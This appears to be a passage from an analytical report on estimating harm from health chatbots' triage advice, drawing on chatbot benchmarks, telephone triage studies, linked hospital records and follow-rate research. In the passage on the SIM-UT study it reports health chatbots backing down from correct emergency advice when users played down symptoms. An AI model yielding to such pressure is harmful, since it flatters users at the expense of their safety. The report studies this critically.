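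A chatbot can make up for a vague message by asking questions. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested this by releasing the facts of each case in stages. In one case, the user first writes only that they feel dizzy and asks what to do. Depending on the details that follow, the right advice could be to eat a snack or call an ambulance. When the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of the replies from 11 models had that as their main message. The researchers had told the models to be brief and action-oriented, which may have discouraged questions. Many of the other replies recommended care too early, so the result does not mean that two-thirds of vague messages lead to under-triage.

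In *ELICITED*, Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) measured how much information a chatbot obtains by asking a patient questions. They built conversations from the records of 4,041 visits to an emergency department. One language model played the triage clinician and could see the patient's age, sex and vital signs. Another played the patient and could reveal only facts found in the record, such as symptoms, medicines and past illnesses. After two questions, the eleven models tested as clinicians had obtained about 19% of the facts the patient could report. They had obtained about 53% after six questions and between 58% and 68% after ten.

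To measure how much the missing facts mattered, the researchers trained a simple statistical classifier to predict the urgency level that hospital staff had recorded, on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Before the patient revealed anything, the classifier was about as uncertain as if all five levels were equally likely. After ten rounds, it was as uncertain as if just under three levels were equally likely, and its top guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 42% for always guessing the most common level.

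A second experiment measured the size of the errors by having the eleven models read finished conversations and choose an urgency level themselves. They under-triaged between 34% and 62% of patients. The models' ranking changed when Zhu and colleagues counted only errors of two or three levels, so the model with the fewest under-triage errors isn't necessarily the one with the fewest large ones. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 made large errors less often than several of the open-weight models. They were also less confident when they placed a patient from the two most urgent levels in one of the two least urgent. Most of the other models were at least as confident in those errors as in their correct answers, so a safeguard that relies on low confidence would not have caught them.

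The two experiments suggest that missing information makes large errors more likely, because a model that can't rule out the distant levels is more likely to pick one. They don't prove this, since the researchers measured the size of errors only on finished conversations. Repeating the second experiment with conversations cut off after two, six and ten rounds would show whether it is true, and would also give an error rate for the short exchanges that Paruchuri and colleagues found to be typical.

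The 34% to 62% range is not an estimate for chatbot users. Zhu and colleagues deliberately included many urgent patients, with nearly half in the top two levels, and they warn against treating the results as performance in real use. Staff also judge the recorded level under time pressure, based partly on how many tests and treatments they expect the patient to need. People at home rarely know their blood pressure or oxygen level, which the models in this study usually had.

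Later messages from a user can also make the advice worse. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three WhatsApp health chatbots in India, South Africa and Kenya, using simulated users based on each service's real ones. The chatbots recognized emergencies in the first few messages, then withdrew their advice when the user played down the symptoms without adding any new facts. After a user remarked that babies sleep a lot, one chatbot agreed that reduced fetal movements at 32 weeks can be normal.

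In the ChatGPT Health test, a relative's reassurance had little effect on the advice given for clear emergencies, but the test used single messages, so the user never argued back. Mittal and colleagues' examples show that repeated pressure can undo correct advice. They can't show how often this happens, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to resist. Simulated users, like simulated callers to a telephone advice line, also may not behave like real ones. The two lead authors work for UserTrace, the company behind the test method.

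### The same answer for different users

Besides the condition and how the user describes it, the error rate depends on facts about the user that may never appear in the message. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and money. They had another language model rate each answer's safety from 1 to 7, first for an unspecified user and then for a user with a detailed profile. People with professional experience in healthcare or finance wrote the profiles to represent low, medium and high vulnerability.

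Without a profile, the answers averaged about 5, or "safe". For highly vulnerable users, the same answers averaged about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users of medium vulnerability, the health answers fell to about 4. The researchers then added up to five personal facts to each question, either those people said they would be most likely to mention or those professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither choice closed the gap. This suggests that auditors have to judge each answer against the person who receives it, because writing more realistic questions isn't enough to fix the problem.

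The study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The profile writers had to consider how unsafe advice might harm each imagined client, so the most vulnerable profiles probably contain more hazards than a typical patient's history. The team also didn't check the scores against human ratings on a large scale.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied the same rating scale to conversations from real users. Volunteers recruited through Clickworker, a website for paid online tasks, provided 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, of which about 8% were about health. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the replies so that OpenAI's models would not be rating their own. Each conversation received the score of its lowest-rated reply, and a score of 3 or less counted as high-risk.

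The high-risk share was 20.6% in Nigeria, 21.5% in India, 22.3% in Brazil and 26.3% in Pakistan. The type of question made a much bigger difference than the country:

| Type of question | Conversations rated high-risk, range across the four countries |
|---|---|
| Managing a condition, including medicines | 39.8–47.7% |
| Symptoms and test results | 33.4–40.3% |
| Emotional wellbeing | 22.7–34.3% |
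| General health information | 7.9–11.9% |

The "one in five" figure therefore depends on the mix of questions people ask. If symptom and condition questions made up half of these conversations instead of about a third, the overall high-risk share would rise from about 22% to about 26% without any change in the answers.

Gemini rated 5,657 of the health conversations a second time, with a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier chats. The share rated high-risk rose from 29.3% to 44.9% overall, and by 13 to 17 percentage points depending on the country. Ratings for fitness questions changed most. In one case, advice to do heavy compound exercises looked nearly harmless until the profile showed that the user had had surgery on the small intestine. These conversations were already riskier than average before the second rating, so an analyst shouldn't add 15 points to the rate for all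 users.

Part of the rise could come from the rating instructions, which allowed the judge to lower the score by a point for vulnerable users. The researchers therefore checked the separate ratings for likelihood of harm, severity and safeguards, where the scoring rules had not changed. All three moved toward greater risk, so the instructions are unlikely to explain the whole rise. However, the same judge gave all the ratings and read the profile first.

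The high-risk share rose from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in every country, for example from 10.9% to 28.9% in India. It then fell for GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria, though that model handled at most 282 conversations in any country. Among 240 users who had asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 about health, the share was 19.0% for GPT-5 and 27.8% for GPT-5.1. The researchers suggest that newer models may refuse less and sustain longer conversations. Because a conversation's lowest-rated reply determines its score, longer conversations would raise the high-risk share even if each reply were as safe as before. The results don't establish that the newer models gave worse advice, but they are evidence against assuming that each release reduces the risk to users.

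No clinician checked Gemini's ratings. One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in each, but nobody measured how many dangerous replies Gemini had rated safe. The volunteers did paid tasks online and were willing to share their chat histories. Among those in India who had asked about health, 76% were men and 57% were aged 18 to 25, an age at which serious illness is rare.

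The rating also doesn't fit any single term of the chain, because a high-risk score already combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Using 20% as P(W | C) and then multiplying by P(I | C, W, F) and S would count both twice. The study is more useful for comparing types of questions and users.

### Estimating the case mix

No chatbot company has published the share of its health conversations that involve an emergency, so analysts have to take a figure from elsewhere or measure it themselves. Services that give triage advice are an obvious source. NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026) covers England's telephone line for urgent medical advice. Of 17.6 million final recommendations, 12% were for an ambulance, 7% for an emergency department and 9% for self-care. For the online version, Digital Health's *NHS 111 online hits one million triage since 2017 launch*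 (2019) reports 24.7% for an ambulance or emergency department and about 13% for self-care. *Use Characteristics and Triage Acuity of a Digital Symptom Checker*, which describes 26,646 assessments in a large health system, reports 20.6% for an ambulance or emergency care and only 1% for managing safely at home.

All three figures are around 20 times the 1% in the example, and there are two reasons not to apply them to a general chatbot. People contact an urgent-care service because they already suspect that something is urgent. The figures also record the advice given, and cautious services send many people to hospital who don't need to go. An analyst can correct for the second problem if the service's accuracy is known. If s is the share of true emergencies that the service sends to emergency care and f is the share of everyone else that it sends there, then

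True share of emergencies = (share sent to emergency care − f) ÷ (s − f)

If s is 80%, the symptom checker's 20.6% implies that the true share of emergencies is 8.6% when f is 15%, but 1% when f is 20%. A five-point difference in the false-alarm rate therefore changes the estimate almost ninefold, and advice logs alone aren't enough to determine which estimate is right.

Samples of real cases avoid that problem but need to be large. Two of Kopka and Feufel's 45 patient cases (4%) were emergencies, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 15%. If clinicians read 1,000 randomly chosen symptom conversations and found ten emergencies, the plausible range would be about 0.5% to 1.8%.

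A company with access to its own logs can estimate the share of emergencies more precisely, for the same effort, by sampling in two stages. Suppose a language model marks 5% of symptom conversations as possible emergencies, and clinicians read 500 marked and 500 unmarked ones. If they find 75 emergencies in the first group and one in the second, the estimated share is 0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 0.2%, or 0.94%. That one unmarked case accounts for a fifth of the estimate, so the clinicians should read more unmarked conversations. The unmarked group will also contain the vaguely described emergencies, which a chatbot is most likely to miss.

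Clinicians often won't be able to tell from 18 words whether a person was in danger, so they should record "cannot tell" as a separate answer. The analyst can then calculate the share of emergencies twice, once counting those conversations as emergencies and once counting them as non-emergencies, and use the two results as a range in later calculations.

### Groups that need separate estimates

An average can hide a small group that suffers much of the harm. Suppose a group makes up 5% of conversations, has emergencies three times as often as other users, and gets wrong advice in those emergencies twice as often. It would account for 24% of all missed emergencies. An audit of 60 vignettes that matched each group's share of conversations would contain three cases from this group, too few to detect the problem. Existing studies give reasons to make separate estimates for at least four groups.

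The first adjustment is for children, because someone else describes their symptoms. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that about 7% of symptom questions concerned the health or development of an infant or child, and that one in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions was on behalf of another person. In the four-country study, 11% of Nigerian women's conversations about health concerned a dependent, compared with 1% of Nigerian men's, so a sample made up mostly of men will contain too few conversations about dependents. The high-risk replies in that study included advice against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been exposed to the disease.

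In pregnancy, ordinary complaints can be signs of danger. A headache with blurred vision at 30 weeks may be preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. One of the WhatsApp chatbots in Mittal and colleagues' test accepted a pregnant user's suggestion that her vaginal bleeding was not a problem. Pregnancy also changes which medicines are safe, so pregnant users need separate estimates of harm from under-triage and from drug advice.

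People with chronic illness face a similar problem with medicines, diet and exercise, and the chatbot may not know about their illness. In the four-country study, conversations from users aged 36 and over were about 1.5 times as likely as those from users aged 18 to 25 to be reclassified as high-risk once the judge saw the user's profile. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute this to the conditions and medicines older users had disclosed. An audit should therefore test the same question with and without the illness in the user's history.

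For people who can't easily reach or afford care, a chatbot may be the only source of advice, with no nurse or pharmacist to correct its mistakes. Some also have a reason to play down their symptoms, because a hospital visit would cost them a day's pay. Even correct advice may not protect them if the nearest emergency department is hours away. An analyst should estimate the chatbot's error rate, the follow rate and the risk of injury separately for this group.

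These groups overlap. A pregnant woman with diabetes who lives far from a clinic belongs to three of them, and adding their totals would count her three times. The analyst should assign each conversation to a single combination of characteristics, and merge combinations with too few cases to give a stable rate.

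## What telephone triage teaches about errors and outcomes

Even with the right case mix, an error rate measures how often advice is wrong, not how often it injures patients. To relate the two, an analyst needs a service that has long given remote advice, and records of what happened to the people it advised. Telephone triage comes closest. Nurses, doctors and trained operators tell callers how urgently they need care without being able to examine them, much as a chatbot does. *The quality, safety and governance of telephone triage and advice services* (Lake, Georgiou and colleagues, 2017) reviews ten systematic reviews of such services, covering studies published from 1978 to 2011. In some countries, researchers can also link call records to hospital records, which nobody has yet done on this scale for chatbots.

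### Where the comparison breaks down

People who answer triage lines are trained and supervised. At the medical helpline for Denmark's capital region, for example, nurses have a three-and-a-half-year degree and take a six-week introductory course, and the helpline regularly audits their calls (Graversen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020, *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*). They work through questions set by software but can overrule it, whereas nobody checks a chatbot's advice in this way before the user reads it. In *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack*, a Dutch study of callers with a suspected stroke, nurses changed the software's urgency level in 43% of calls, which made the triage modestly safer.

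Telephone services can also act on their own advice. Operators at England's NHS 111 line can send an ambulance or book some appointments, as *To what extent do callers follow the advice given* describes. The operators have no clinical training. They transfer about half of all calls to a local urgent-care provider, where a clinician, usually a nurse, typically calls the patient back and triages the problem again.

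Each of these arrangements gives the service another chance to catch a mistake. If a chatbot and a telephone line gave wrong first advice equally often, the chatbot would probably injure more people. The telephone evidence is therefore more useful for learning how error rates relate to outcomes than for estimating a chatbot's injury rate directly.

### Real callers and simulated callers

*Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care* (Huibers et al., 2011) reviewed studies of lines that people ring when their doctor's office is closed. On average, triage was safe in 97% of real calls (ten studies) and in 89% of real calls about highly urgent problems (five studies). But in ten studies where researchers had people ring up and pretend to have a highly urgent problem, triage was safe in only 46% of calls on average, with results ranging from 9% to 100%.

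Huibers and colleagues counted triage as unsafe if it could harm the patient by underestimating the urgency or by not referring the patient to a high enough level of care. Over-triage therefore counted as safe. A call could count as unsafe even if nobody was harmed, so the 3% of real calls counted as unsafe is not an injury rate.

The 97% is high partly because most callers are not in danger. If only 3% of callers needed any care, a service that told everyone to stay at home would be safe in 97% of calls. The 89% for highly urgent calls better shows how services handle serious illness. Huibers and colleagues write that about 10% of real contacts were unsafe, which is close to the 11% for highly urgent calls, not the 3% for all calls.

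The review also misstates the result of one French study of 245 urgent calls. It reports that 70% of the calls were unsafe, but removing the study raises the average from 89% to 93%, which is possible only if about 70% were safe.

Case mix explains much of the drop from 97% to 89%, but it can't explain the drop from 89% to 46%, since both figures are for highly urgent problems. Several other differences could explain that second drop. Researchers who write a simulated case decide the right answer beforehand, so any departure from it counts as an error. When experts review a real call afterwards, they may accept several decisions as reasonable, and Huibers and colleagues note that a problem that seemed highly urgent on the telephone often looks less urgent later. The services also differed, with six of the ten simulated studies testing emergency departments and urgent-care centers.

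A Dutch experiment shows that simulated callers also behave differently from real ones. In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* (Derkx, Rethans and colleagues, 2008), trained actors made 357 calls to 17 out-of-hours centers, and no center detected them. In one case, a parent says that a five-year-old boy has vomited and asks whether to give him paracetamol. In a second version, the boy also fell that afternoon and has a swelling on the back of his head, but the parent mentions this only if asked about a head injury. A panel of doctors had agreed that the first boy could stay at home and that a doctor should see the second that evening.

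| Case | Advice the panel required | Calls with the right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Child with fever | Self-care | 100% |
| Adult with nosebleed | Self-care | 96% |
| Same, with recent bruises | Visit that evening | 2% |
| Adult with fever | Self-care | 94% |
| Same, after taking malaria tablets irregularly | Visit that evening | 22% |
| Child vomiting | Self-care | 96% |
| Same, after a head injury | Visit that evening | 2% |

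Overall, the centers gave the right advice in 58% of calls and underestimated the urgency in 41%. Advising every caller to stay at home would have been right almost as often (57%), because four of the seven cases needed only self-care. The staff asked only 21% of the questions the panel considered obligatory. They advised a visit in 17 of the 153 calls that needed one, and in seven of those 17 the researchers could find no clinical reason for the advice. Scoring only the final advice would have counted these seven calls as good triage.

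To turn such a result into a real miss rate, an analyst needs to know how often real callers volunteer the crucial fact. If 70% of parents mentioned the fall without being asked, and staff always acted on it, the miss rate for the head injury would drop from 98% to 29%. Similarly, chatbot tests in which simulated patients withhold facts until asked measure how well the chatbot asks questions. The more often real users volunteer those facts, the more these tests overstate real errors.

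The panel's answers may also have been stricter than ordinary practice. On six occasions a doctor rang back the caller who had taken malaria tablets, and on four of them still advised self-care. Derkx and colleagues left out cases that needed immediate care, so their results don't apply to heart attacks or strokes.

An analyst can't tell from the gap between 89% and 46% which figure is closer to the truth. The 46% figure doesn't show that telephone services mishandle half of all emergencies. Unsafe triage was about five times as common in simulated calls (54% against 11%), but it would also be wrong to divide a chatbot's error rate on simulated cases by five. The ratio combines differences in callers, cases, services and marking, and these may be quite different for a chatbot.

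Newer ratings of real calls are somewhat worse than the 97% average. Graversen and colleagues had 24 physicians listen to 1,294 recorded calls from two Danish services, without being told which kind of professional had answered. They found clinically relevant under-triage in 3.7% of calls taken by nurses with decision software, 6.1% by hospital and other physicians, and 7.3% by general practitioners. The nurses over-triaged about twice as often as the general practitioners. The raters tended to rate calls handled by their own profession more favorably, and only one physician rated each call.

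### Whether experts can recognize an unsafe call

Most of the evidence on real calls depends on experts judging them correctly. Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Limited reliability of experts' assessment of telephone triage in primary care patients*, using recordings of Dutch callers who had chest discomfort. In 15 of the calls, the service had missed an acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or a related blockage of blood flow to the heart. The other 120 calls, in which it had not missed one, came from people of the same sex and similar age. Fifteen experts rated the calls without knowing the outcomes.

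Blinding matters because a reviewer who knows that the patient had a heart attack will find warning signs in almost any conversation. According to the companion study *Missed acute coronary syndrome during telephone triage* (2020), this hindsight bias hampers services' official investigations of serious events. Such events are rare, and missed coronary syndromes are the most common kind.

The blinded experts rated 73% of the missed cases as unsafe, compared with 23% of the others, so their judgments were informative about outcomes. But they agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance (an intraclass correlation of 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement). When they tried to identify callers with a coronary syndrome, they caught 86% of the missed cases but wrongly suspected the syndrome in about half of the other callers.

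The experts rated 11 missed cases and 27 other calls as unsafe. Missed cases made up one in nine calls in the study, far more than in ordinary practice. If they made up one in 200 calls about chest discomfort, only about one unsafe rating in 60 would belong to a patient with a missed coronary syndrome. The experts could still be right about the rest, since staff can handle a call dangerously even when the caller turns out to be well. But nobody could work out the number of injuries from the number of unsafe calls.

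The low agreement is also a reason for caution about physicians' ratings of chatbot answers, particularly when a single physician rates each answer, as in the study by Draelos and colleagues. Written answers may be easier to judge than recorded conversations, but an analyst should still have several physicians rate the same sample and report how closely they agree before using the ratings to estimate harm.

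### Following callers to hospital

Outcome linkage replaces the expert's opinion with a record of what happened to the patient afterwards. It also loses fewer patients than asking each one for consent. *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage* (Manten, Melessen and colleagues, 2026), a recent Dutch study of callers with chest pain, had consent and complete data for only 280 of 1,254 eligible patients.

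*Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) followed 98,946 calls made between April 2019 and October 2020. An NHS 111 operator triaged each patient first, and then a clinician at one of three urgent-care providers in the North West of England triaged the patient again. NHS England matched the call records to hospital records by patient number and date of birth.

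The researchers looked for patients whom the clinician had placed in a low-urgency category (care within 24 hours, a routine appointment or self-care) but who were admitted to hospital within 24 hours. They found nearly 1,500, or 1.5%, and described these cases as "potential" under-triage. The 1.5% is a share of all calls, although the abstract can be read as saying that 1.5% of the patients given low-urgency advice were admitted.

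The same patients, rated low-urgency but admitted to hospital within a day, made up 18.6% of the 7,931 callers admitted in that time. The 1.5% is a rate per call, which a service needs to estimate its total, while the 18.6% is closer to P(W | C), the chance that a patient with a serious condition gets the wrong advice. An analyst who confused the two would be off by a factor of 12.

Sexton and colleagues also measured seriousness by the urgency level that emergency staff assigned when the patient arrived. Of 3,003 patients whom staff placed in the top two levels, 493 (16%) had been rated low urgency on the telephone. Only half of those 493 were admitted, so two reasonable definitions of a serious case cover largely different patients.

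The clinicians varied widely even though they all used the same software. After adjusting for symptoms, age and other factors, the researchers estimated that a clinician near the top of the range had about 16 times the odds of potential under-triage, measured by admission, of one near the bottom. The odds at one provider were 5.6 times those at another. They were also about 1.7 times as high for calls between midnight and 6 a.m. as for afternoon calls, and about 1.7 times as high for calls shorter than five minutes as for calls of 10 to 15 minutes. Some of this variation may reflect differences between patients that the records didn't capture, but the average rate still describes few individual clinicians well. A fault in a widely used chatbot model can affect everyone who describes the same symptoms, rather than only the callers who reach a particular nurse.

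Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, linked a much larger set of records, 3.6 million calls about adults in Yorkshire and the Humber between 2013 and 2017. People often quote their finding that 11% of callers went to an emergency department within 48 hours despite low-urgency advice, and that hospitals admitted 37% of those who went. Sexton and colleagues, for instance, give the 11% as the share of callers told to care for themselves. In fact it covers two groups, callers told to care for themselves and callers told to see a family doctor or another community service:

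| Advice | Went to an emergency department within 48 hours |
|---|---|
| Self-care | 18.2% |
| Primary or community care | 8.5% |
| Both groups together | 10.5% |

The 37% is a share of the 289,748 people in the two groups who went to an emergency department. The same people make up 3.8% of everyone given either kind of advice.

Even the 3.8% is a poor measure of wrong advice. The "primary or community care" group includes people told to see a doctor within one or two hours, who made up 59% of those in the group who went to an emergency department. Many may have seen a doctor as advised and then been sent to hospital, but the researchers had no family doctor records and couldn't check. The self-care group includes people who hung up before receiving any advice. Half of those in this group who went to an emergency department arrived within about an hour of calling, which suggests that many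 had never intended to stay at home.

Lewis and colleagues also describe 88% of the attenders as urgent. *Creating a Real-World Linked Research Platform*, which describes the database, takes an urgent classification to imply that the telephone advice was insufficient. But "urgent" here covers everyone who received a test, treatment or referral that required a full emergency department. A patient who had an X-ray for a sprained ankle could count as urgent, even though the advice to see a family doctor first might have been sensible.

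Hospitals admitted 37% of the people who went to an emergency department after NHS 111 gave them low-urgency advice, but only 16% of those who went because it had told them to make their own way there. Mistakes made on the call were probably being corrected afterwards, by patients who recognized that they were getting worse and by doctors who sent others in.

### Why an admission is not an injury

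An admission after a triage call shows only that a doctor thought the patient needed a hospital bed. The telephone advice may still have been reasonable when it was given, because the patient could have got worse afterwards or been admitted for an unrelated problem. Even if the advice was wrong, better advice might not have changed the result, since many patients who need a bed are no worse off for arriving six hours later.

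Length of stay gives some idea of how much this matters. In the study by Sexton and colleagues, 63% of the potentially under-triaged patients who were admitted went home within a day, and a few of them had come in for planned procedures. Leaving out short stays would reduce the rate from 1.5% of calls to about 0.5%. But that rate would still count longer illnesses rather than injuries, and it would exclude any patient whom a short admission had saved from something worse.

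The decision to admit also depends on more than the illness. Among callers who went to an emergency department after NHS 111 had advised self-care, hospitals admitted nearly 60% of those aged 75 and over but just over 20% of those under 45. Older patients are often sicker, but doctors may also admit them because they have nobody at home to look after them.

Admissions can also miss injuries. The count leaves out people who die at home and people who arrive on the third day, after the researchers' follow-up has ended. If a patient with a heart attack arrives late and loses heart muscle as a result, the record shows the same admission that prompt advice would have produced. The number of admissions after low-urgency advice is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on harm. These admissions are best used as a list of cases for clinicians to review, to judge whether earlier care would have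 made a difference in each.

There is often time to correct a mistake. In the Dutch study *Nurse telephone triage in out-of-hours GP practice*, about a third of the patients whom a nurse had handled alone came back for another consultation. Huibers and colleagues point out that most conditions don't deteriorate quickly and that worried patients seek help again.

Researchers who have tried to count harm directly have reached very different figures because they defined it differently. Among the studies in that review, one found "risk incidents" in 0.023% of calls to a nurse line, none with critical outcomes. Researchers in another judged that 22% of calls to an out-of-hours service could have threatened patient safety, and that 3% involved errors with potentially serious consequences. A third found clinical harm in 2% of calls that staff had not forwarded to a doctor. The highest of these figures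 is almost a thousand times the lowest, so an analyst who applies one to a chatbot has to use the same definition of harm.

### Trials that counted deaths

None of these studies shows what would have happened to the same callers without telephone triage. Randomized trials can show this by comparing similar groups of patients, so they measure net harm.

The best-known study is *Safety and effectiveness of nurse telephone consultation* (Lattimer, George and colleagues, 1998). For a year, a group of family doctors covering 97,000 patients in Wiltshire, England, had nurses answer out-of-hours calls on randomly chosen evenings and weekends, while doctors handled the calls as usual on the others. The nurses dealt with half of their calls without involving a doctor. Across all 14,492 calls, the researchers counted deaths within seven days, emergency admissions within three days and visits to the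 emergency department.

They concluded that the two arrangements were equivalent on all three measures. Huibers and colleagues report a "significant" difference in deaths, 0.9% with nurses and 0.8% without, which conflicts with the trial's conclusion. With about 7,200 calls in each group, those percentages would mean roughly 65 and 58 deaths, a difference that chance could easily produce.

A finding of equivalence still allowed for some increase in deaths. The researchers expected about 54 deaths in the control group and set the limits in advance at 80% to 125% of that group's deaths. Up to 13 extra deaths, or nearly two for every thousand calls, would therefore have fallen within the limits. The trial may have been unable to rule out an even larger increase. If each group had exactly 54 deaths, an ordinary 90% confidence interval would still allow for 37% more deaths with nurses, or about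 20.

The trial also tested nurses working with many safeguards. They had six weeks of training, and they passed on every call about a baby under one year old and nearly all second calls about the same patient on the same day. Any caller could ask to speak to a doctor. The result supports this arrangement as a whole and can't be applied to advice given without these safeguards.

Campbell, Fletcher and colleagues (2014), in *Telephone triage for management of same-day consultation requests in general practice*, ran a larger trial, known as ESTEEM, during office hours. They randomly assigned 42 British practices to have a doctor telephone patients who asked for a same-day appointment, to have a nurse with decision software do so, or to carry on as usual. Receptionists left out people seeking emergency care. The researchers counted deaths within seven days among all 20,990 patients, and emergency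 admissions within seven days among the 16,211 whose medical records they reviewed:

| Group | Deaths | Patients with an emergency admission | Odds of admission compared with usual care (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor triage | 5 | 59 | 1.17 (0.75–1.85) |
| Nurse triage | 2 | 69 | 1.31 (0.83–2.07) |
| Usual care | 1 | 52 | – |

Two independent reviewers concluded that none of the deaths was connected with the trial. Five of the six deaths were in the doctor triage group and one was in the usual care group, but with so few deaths, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The admissions are more informative. Under usual care, about nine patients in every thousand had an emergency admission. The top of the interval for nurse triage was roughly ten more per thousand, so the trial could not exclude a doubling. Campbell and colleagues say that they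 had not designed it to detect differences in safety.

Most patients in ESTEEM also had further contact with a clinician. Only 21% of those triaged by a doctor and 8% of those triaged by a nurse had no further primary-care contact within 28 days and no admission within seven. At least one more professional therefore usually had a chance to catch a telephone mistake before it could injure anyone.

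Pooling the trials has not settled whether telephone consultation is safe. Chair, Chien and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Telephone Consultation on Safety, Service Use, Patient Satisfaction, and Workload*, reviewed eight trials with 40,002 participants, and none reported an increase in deaths, emergency visits or admissions. But for the comparison with standard care, the reviewers rated the evidence on adverse events as very low certainty, and ESTEEM was the only trial in that group to report deaths from all causes.

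Some callers die within a week whatever advice they receive, which makes any extra deaths hard to detect. If 0.8% of callers in the control group die within a week, a trial would need about 130,000 calls in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting one extra death per 1,000 calls. It would need about 12.5 million calls in each group to have the same chance of detecting one extra death per 10,000 calls.

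## How often people follow the advice

The next factor is P(F | C, W), the probability that a person with a dangerous condition who receives wrong advice will follow it. Nobody has measured this for chatbots, so an analyst has to estimate it by combining studies that recorded what callers did after telephone advice, asked symptom checker users what they planned to do, or gave volunteers written cases to solve with a chatbot's help.

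### After a telephone call

Most callers follow a telephone nurse's advice. Purc-Stephenson and Thrasher (2012), in *Patient compliance with telephone triage recommendations*, pooled 13 studies and found that callers followed the advice 62% of the time overall, but less often when told to see a family doctor. Lake and colleagues quote the median rates for each kind of advice from another 2012 review, by Blank and colleagues.

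The most detailed records come from Australia, where Tran, Gibson and colleagues (2017) linked 11,088 calls to a national helpline with records of emergency visits, hospital admissions and claims for doctors' consultations. Their paper, *Compliance with telephone triage advice among adults aged 45 years and older*, also compares the results with a similar Canadian study. For England, *To what extent do callers follow the advice given* covers 759,138 episodes in London in which NHS 111 recorded its advice.

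| Evidence | Followed self-care advice | Followed advice to see a doctor | Followed advice to go to an emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues, median of studies | 77% | 66% | 75% |
| Purc-Stephenson and Thrasher, pooled | 79% | 44% | 63% |
| Tran and colleagues, Australia | 78% | 65% | 69% |
| Canadian linkage study | 84% | 43% | 52% |
| NHS 111, London | 81% | 35% | 43% |

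The rates for self-care are close together, while those for seeing a doctor run from 35% to 66%. Gaps in the records probably explain much of the difference. Researchers count self-care advice as followed when they find no later visit, so every visit missing from the records looks like obedience. They count the other two kinds as followed only when they do find a visit, so the same gap looks like disobedience. The London researchers had records from out-of-hours doctors but not from ordinary daytime practices, and they found no further contact for 54% of callers told to use primary or community care. Some of those callers must simply have seen their own doctor. The Canadian study failed to link 22% of its records, compared with 0.4% in Australia, and its results differ from the Australian ones in just this way: higher for self-care and lower for the rest. (It also had far more young children,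 so linkage may not be the whole reason.)

Very different behavior can also count as following advice. Tran and colleagues counted a trip to hospital as following the advice to see a doctor within a day. After 33% of the calls in which callers got this advice, the patient went to an emergency department or hospital within 24 hours. After 32%, the patient saw a doctor within about two days, and after 35%, the patient did neither in time. ChatGPT Health gave similar advice in every emergency it under-triaged. If chatbot users behaved like these callers, about a third would go to hospital anyway, and another third would wait longer than the chatbot had suggested.

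Some callers who don't follow emergency advice still get care. In 1,638 calls, the nurse advised going to an emergency department at once, and 514 of those patients had not gone within a day. Of those 514, 152 saw a doctor on the same day or the next.

Callers' plans before the call make a large difference to what they do afterward. Those who had meant to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department had about 2.6 times the odds of going, compared with those who had planned to stay at home, whether the nurse told them to go or gave low-urgency advice. Any follow rate therefore includes some people who would have done the same thing without the call. However, nurses sometimes asked about the plan late in the conversation, so the advice may have influenced the answer.

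Access to care also affects whether people follow advice. When advised to go to an emergency department, callers in rural and remote areas had about two-thirds the odds of going that city callers had. Callers with very high psychological distress had less than half the odds of those with little distress. Others misunderstood the advice. Purc-Stephenson and Thrasher list, among the reasons for not following it, that patients reported hearing something different from what the nurse had recorded.

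### Intentions, self-reports and records

Studies of symptom checkers rarely have attendance records. Most rely on stated intentions, which are what users say they plan to do, usually within minutes of reading the advice. Some use self-reports, in which people say later what they did. Stating an intention takes no effort, and users do it before they learn that the clinic is closed or feel the pain get worse. Self-reports depend on memory and on who replies.

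The figures for intentions and self-reports are mostly high. In *Health Information Seeking From an Intelligent Web-Based Symptom Checker*, 76% of users of the symptom checker Buoy said they intended to follow its advice. In *Factors Influencing the Use of Online Symptom Checkers in the United Kingdom*, 28% of people who had received a recommendation said they always followed such advice and 60% said they mostly did. The one follow-up of individual users found a lower rate. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, a systematic review, describes a Dutch website that asked 192 patients about their intentions. Only 35 answered a later survey, and 20 of them (57%) said they had done what the site advised. With so few replies, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 70%.

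Comparing users' plans before and after they use a product gives a better measure of its influence. *Association of Use of Online Symptom Checkers With Patients' Plans* (Winn, Somai and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for 158,083 sessions with Buoy, a symptom checker. Among users who were sure of their plans both times, 32% chose less urgent care afterwards, 65% kept the same level and 4% chose more urgent care. The 32% is probably too high, because only the second question included "watch and wait" and self-treatment as answers. Anyone who had always meant to stay at home could not say so at first, and would then appear to have changed plans.

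People who have already sought care change their plans less. In *Patients' Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment*, patients in a British doctor's waiting room tried the symptom checker Ada, and 86% said it made no difference to what they would do next. Of the 69 who would have done something else, 63 would have chosen a less urgent option.

The closest evidence to a chatbot comes from Symptomate, a free triage website. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, compared its older questionnaire with a new version in which a language model handles the conversation. The same statistical engine chooses the advice in both. These are the shares of users who said they intended to follow it:

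| Advice | Conversation | Questionnaire |
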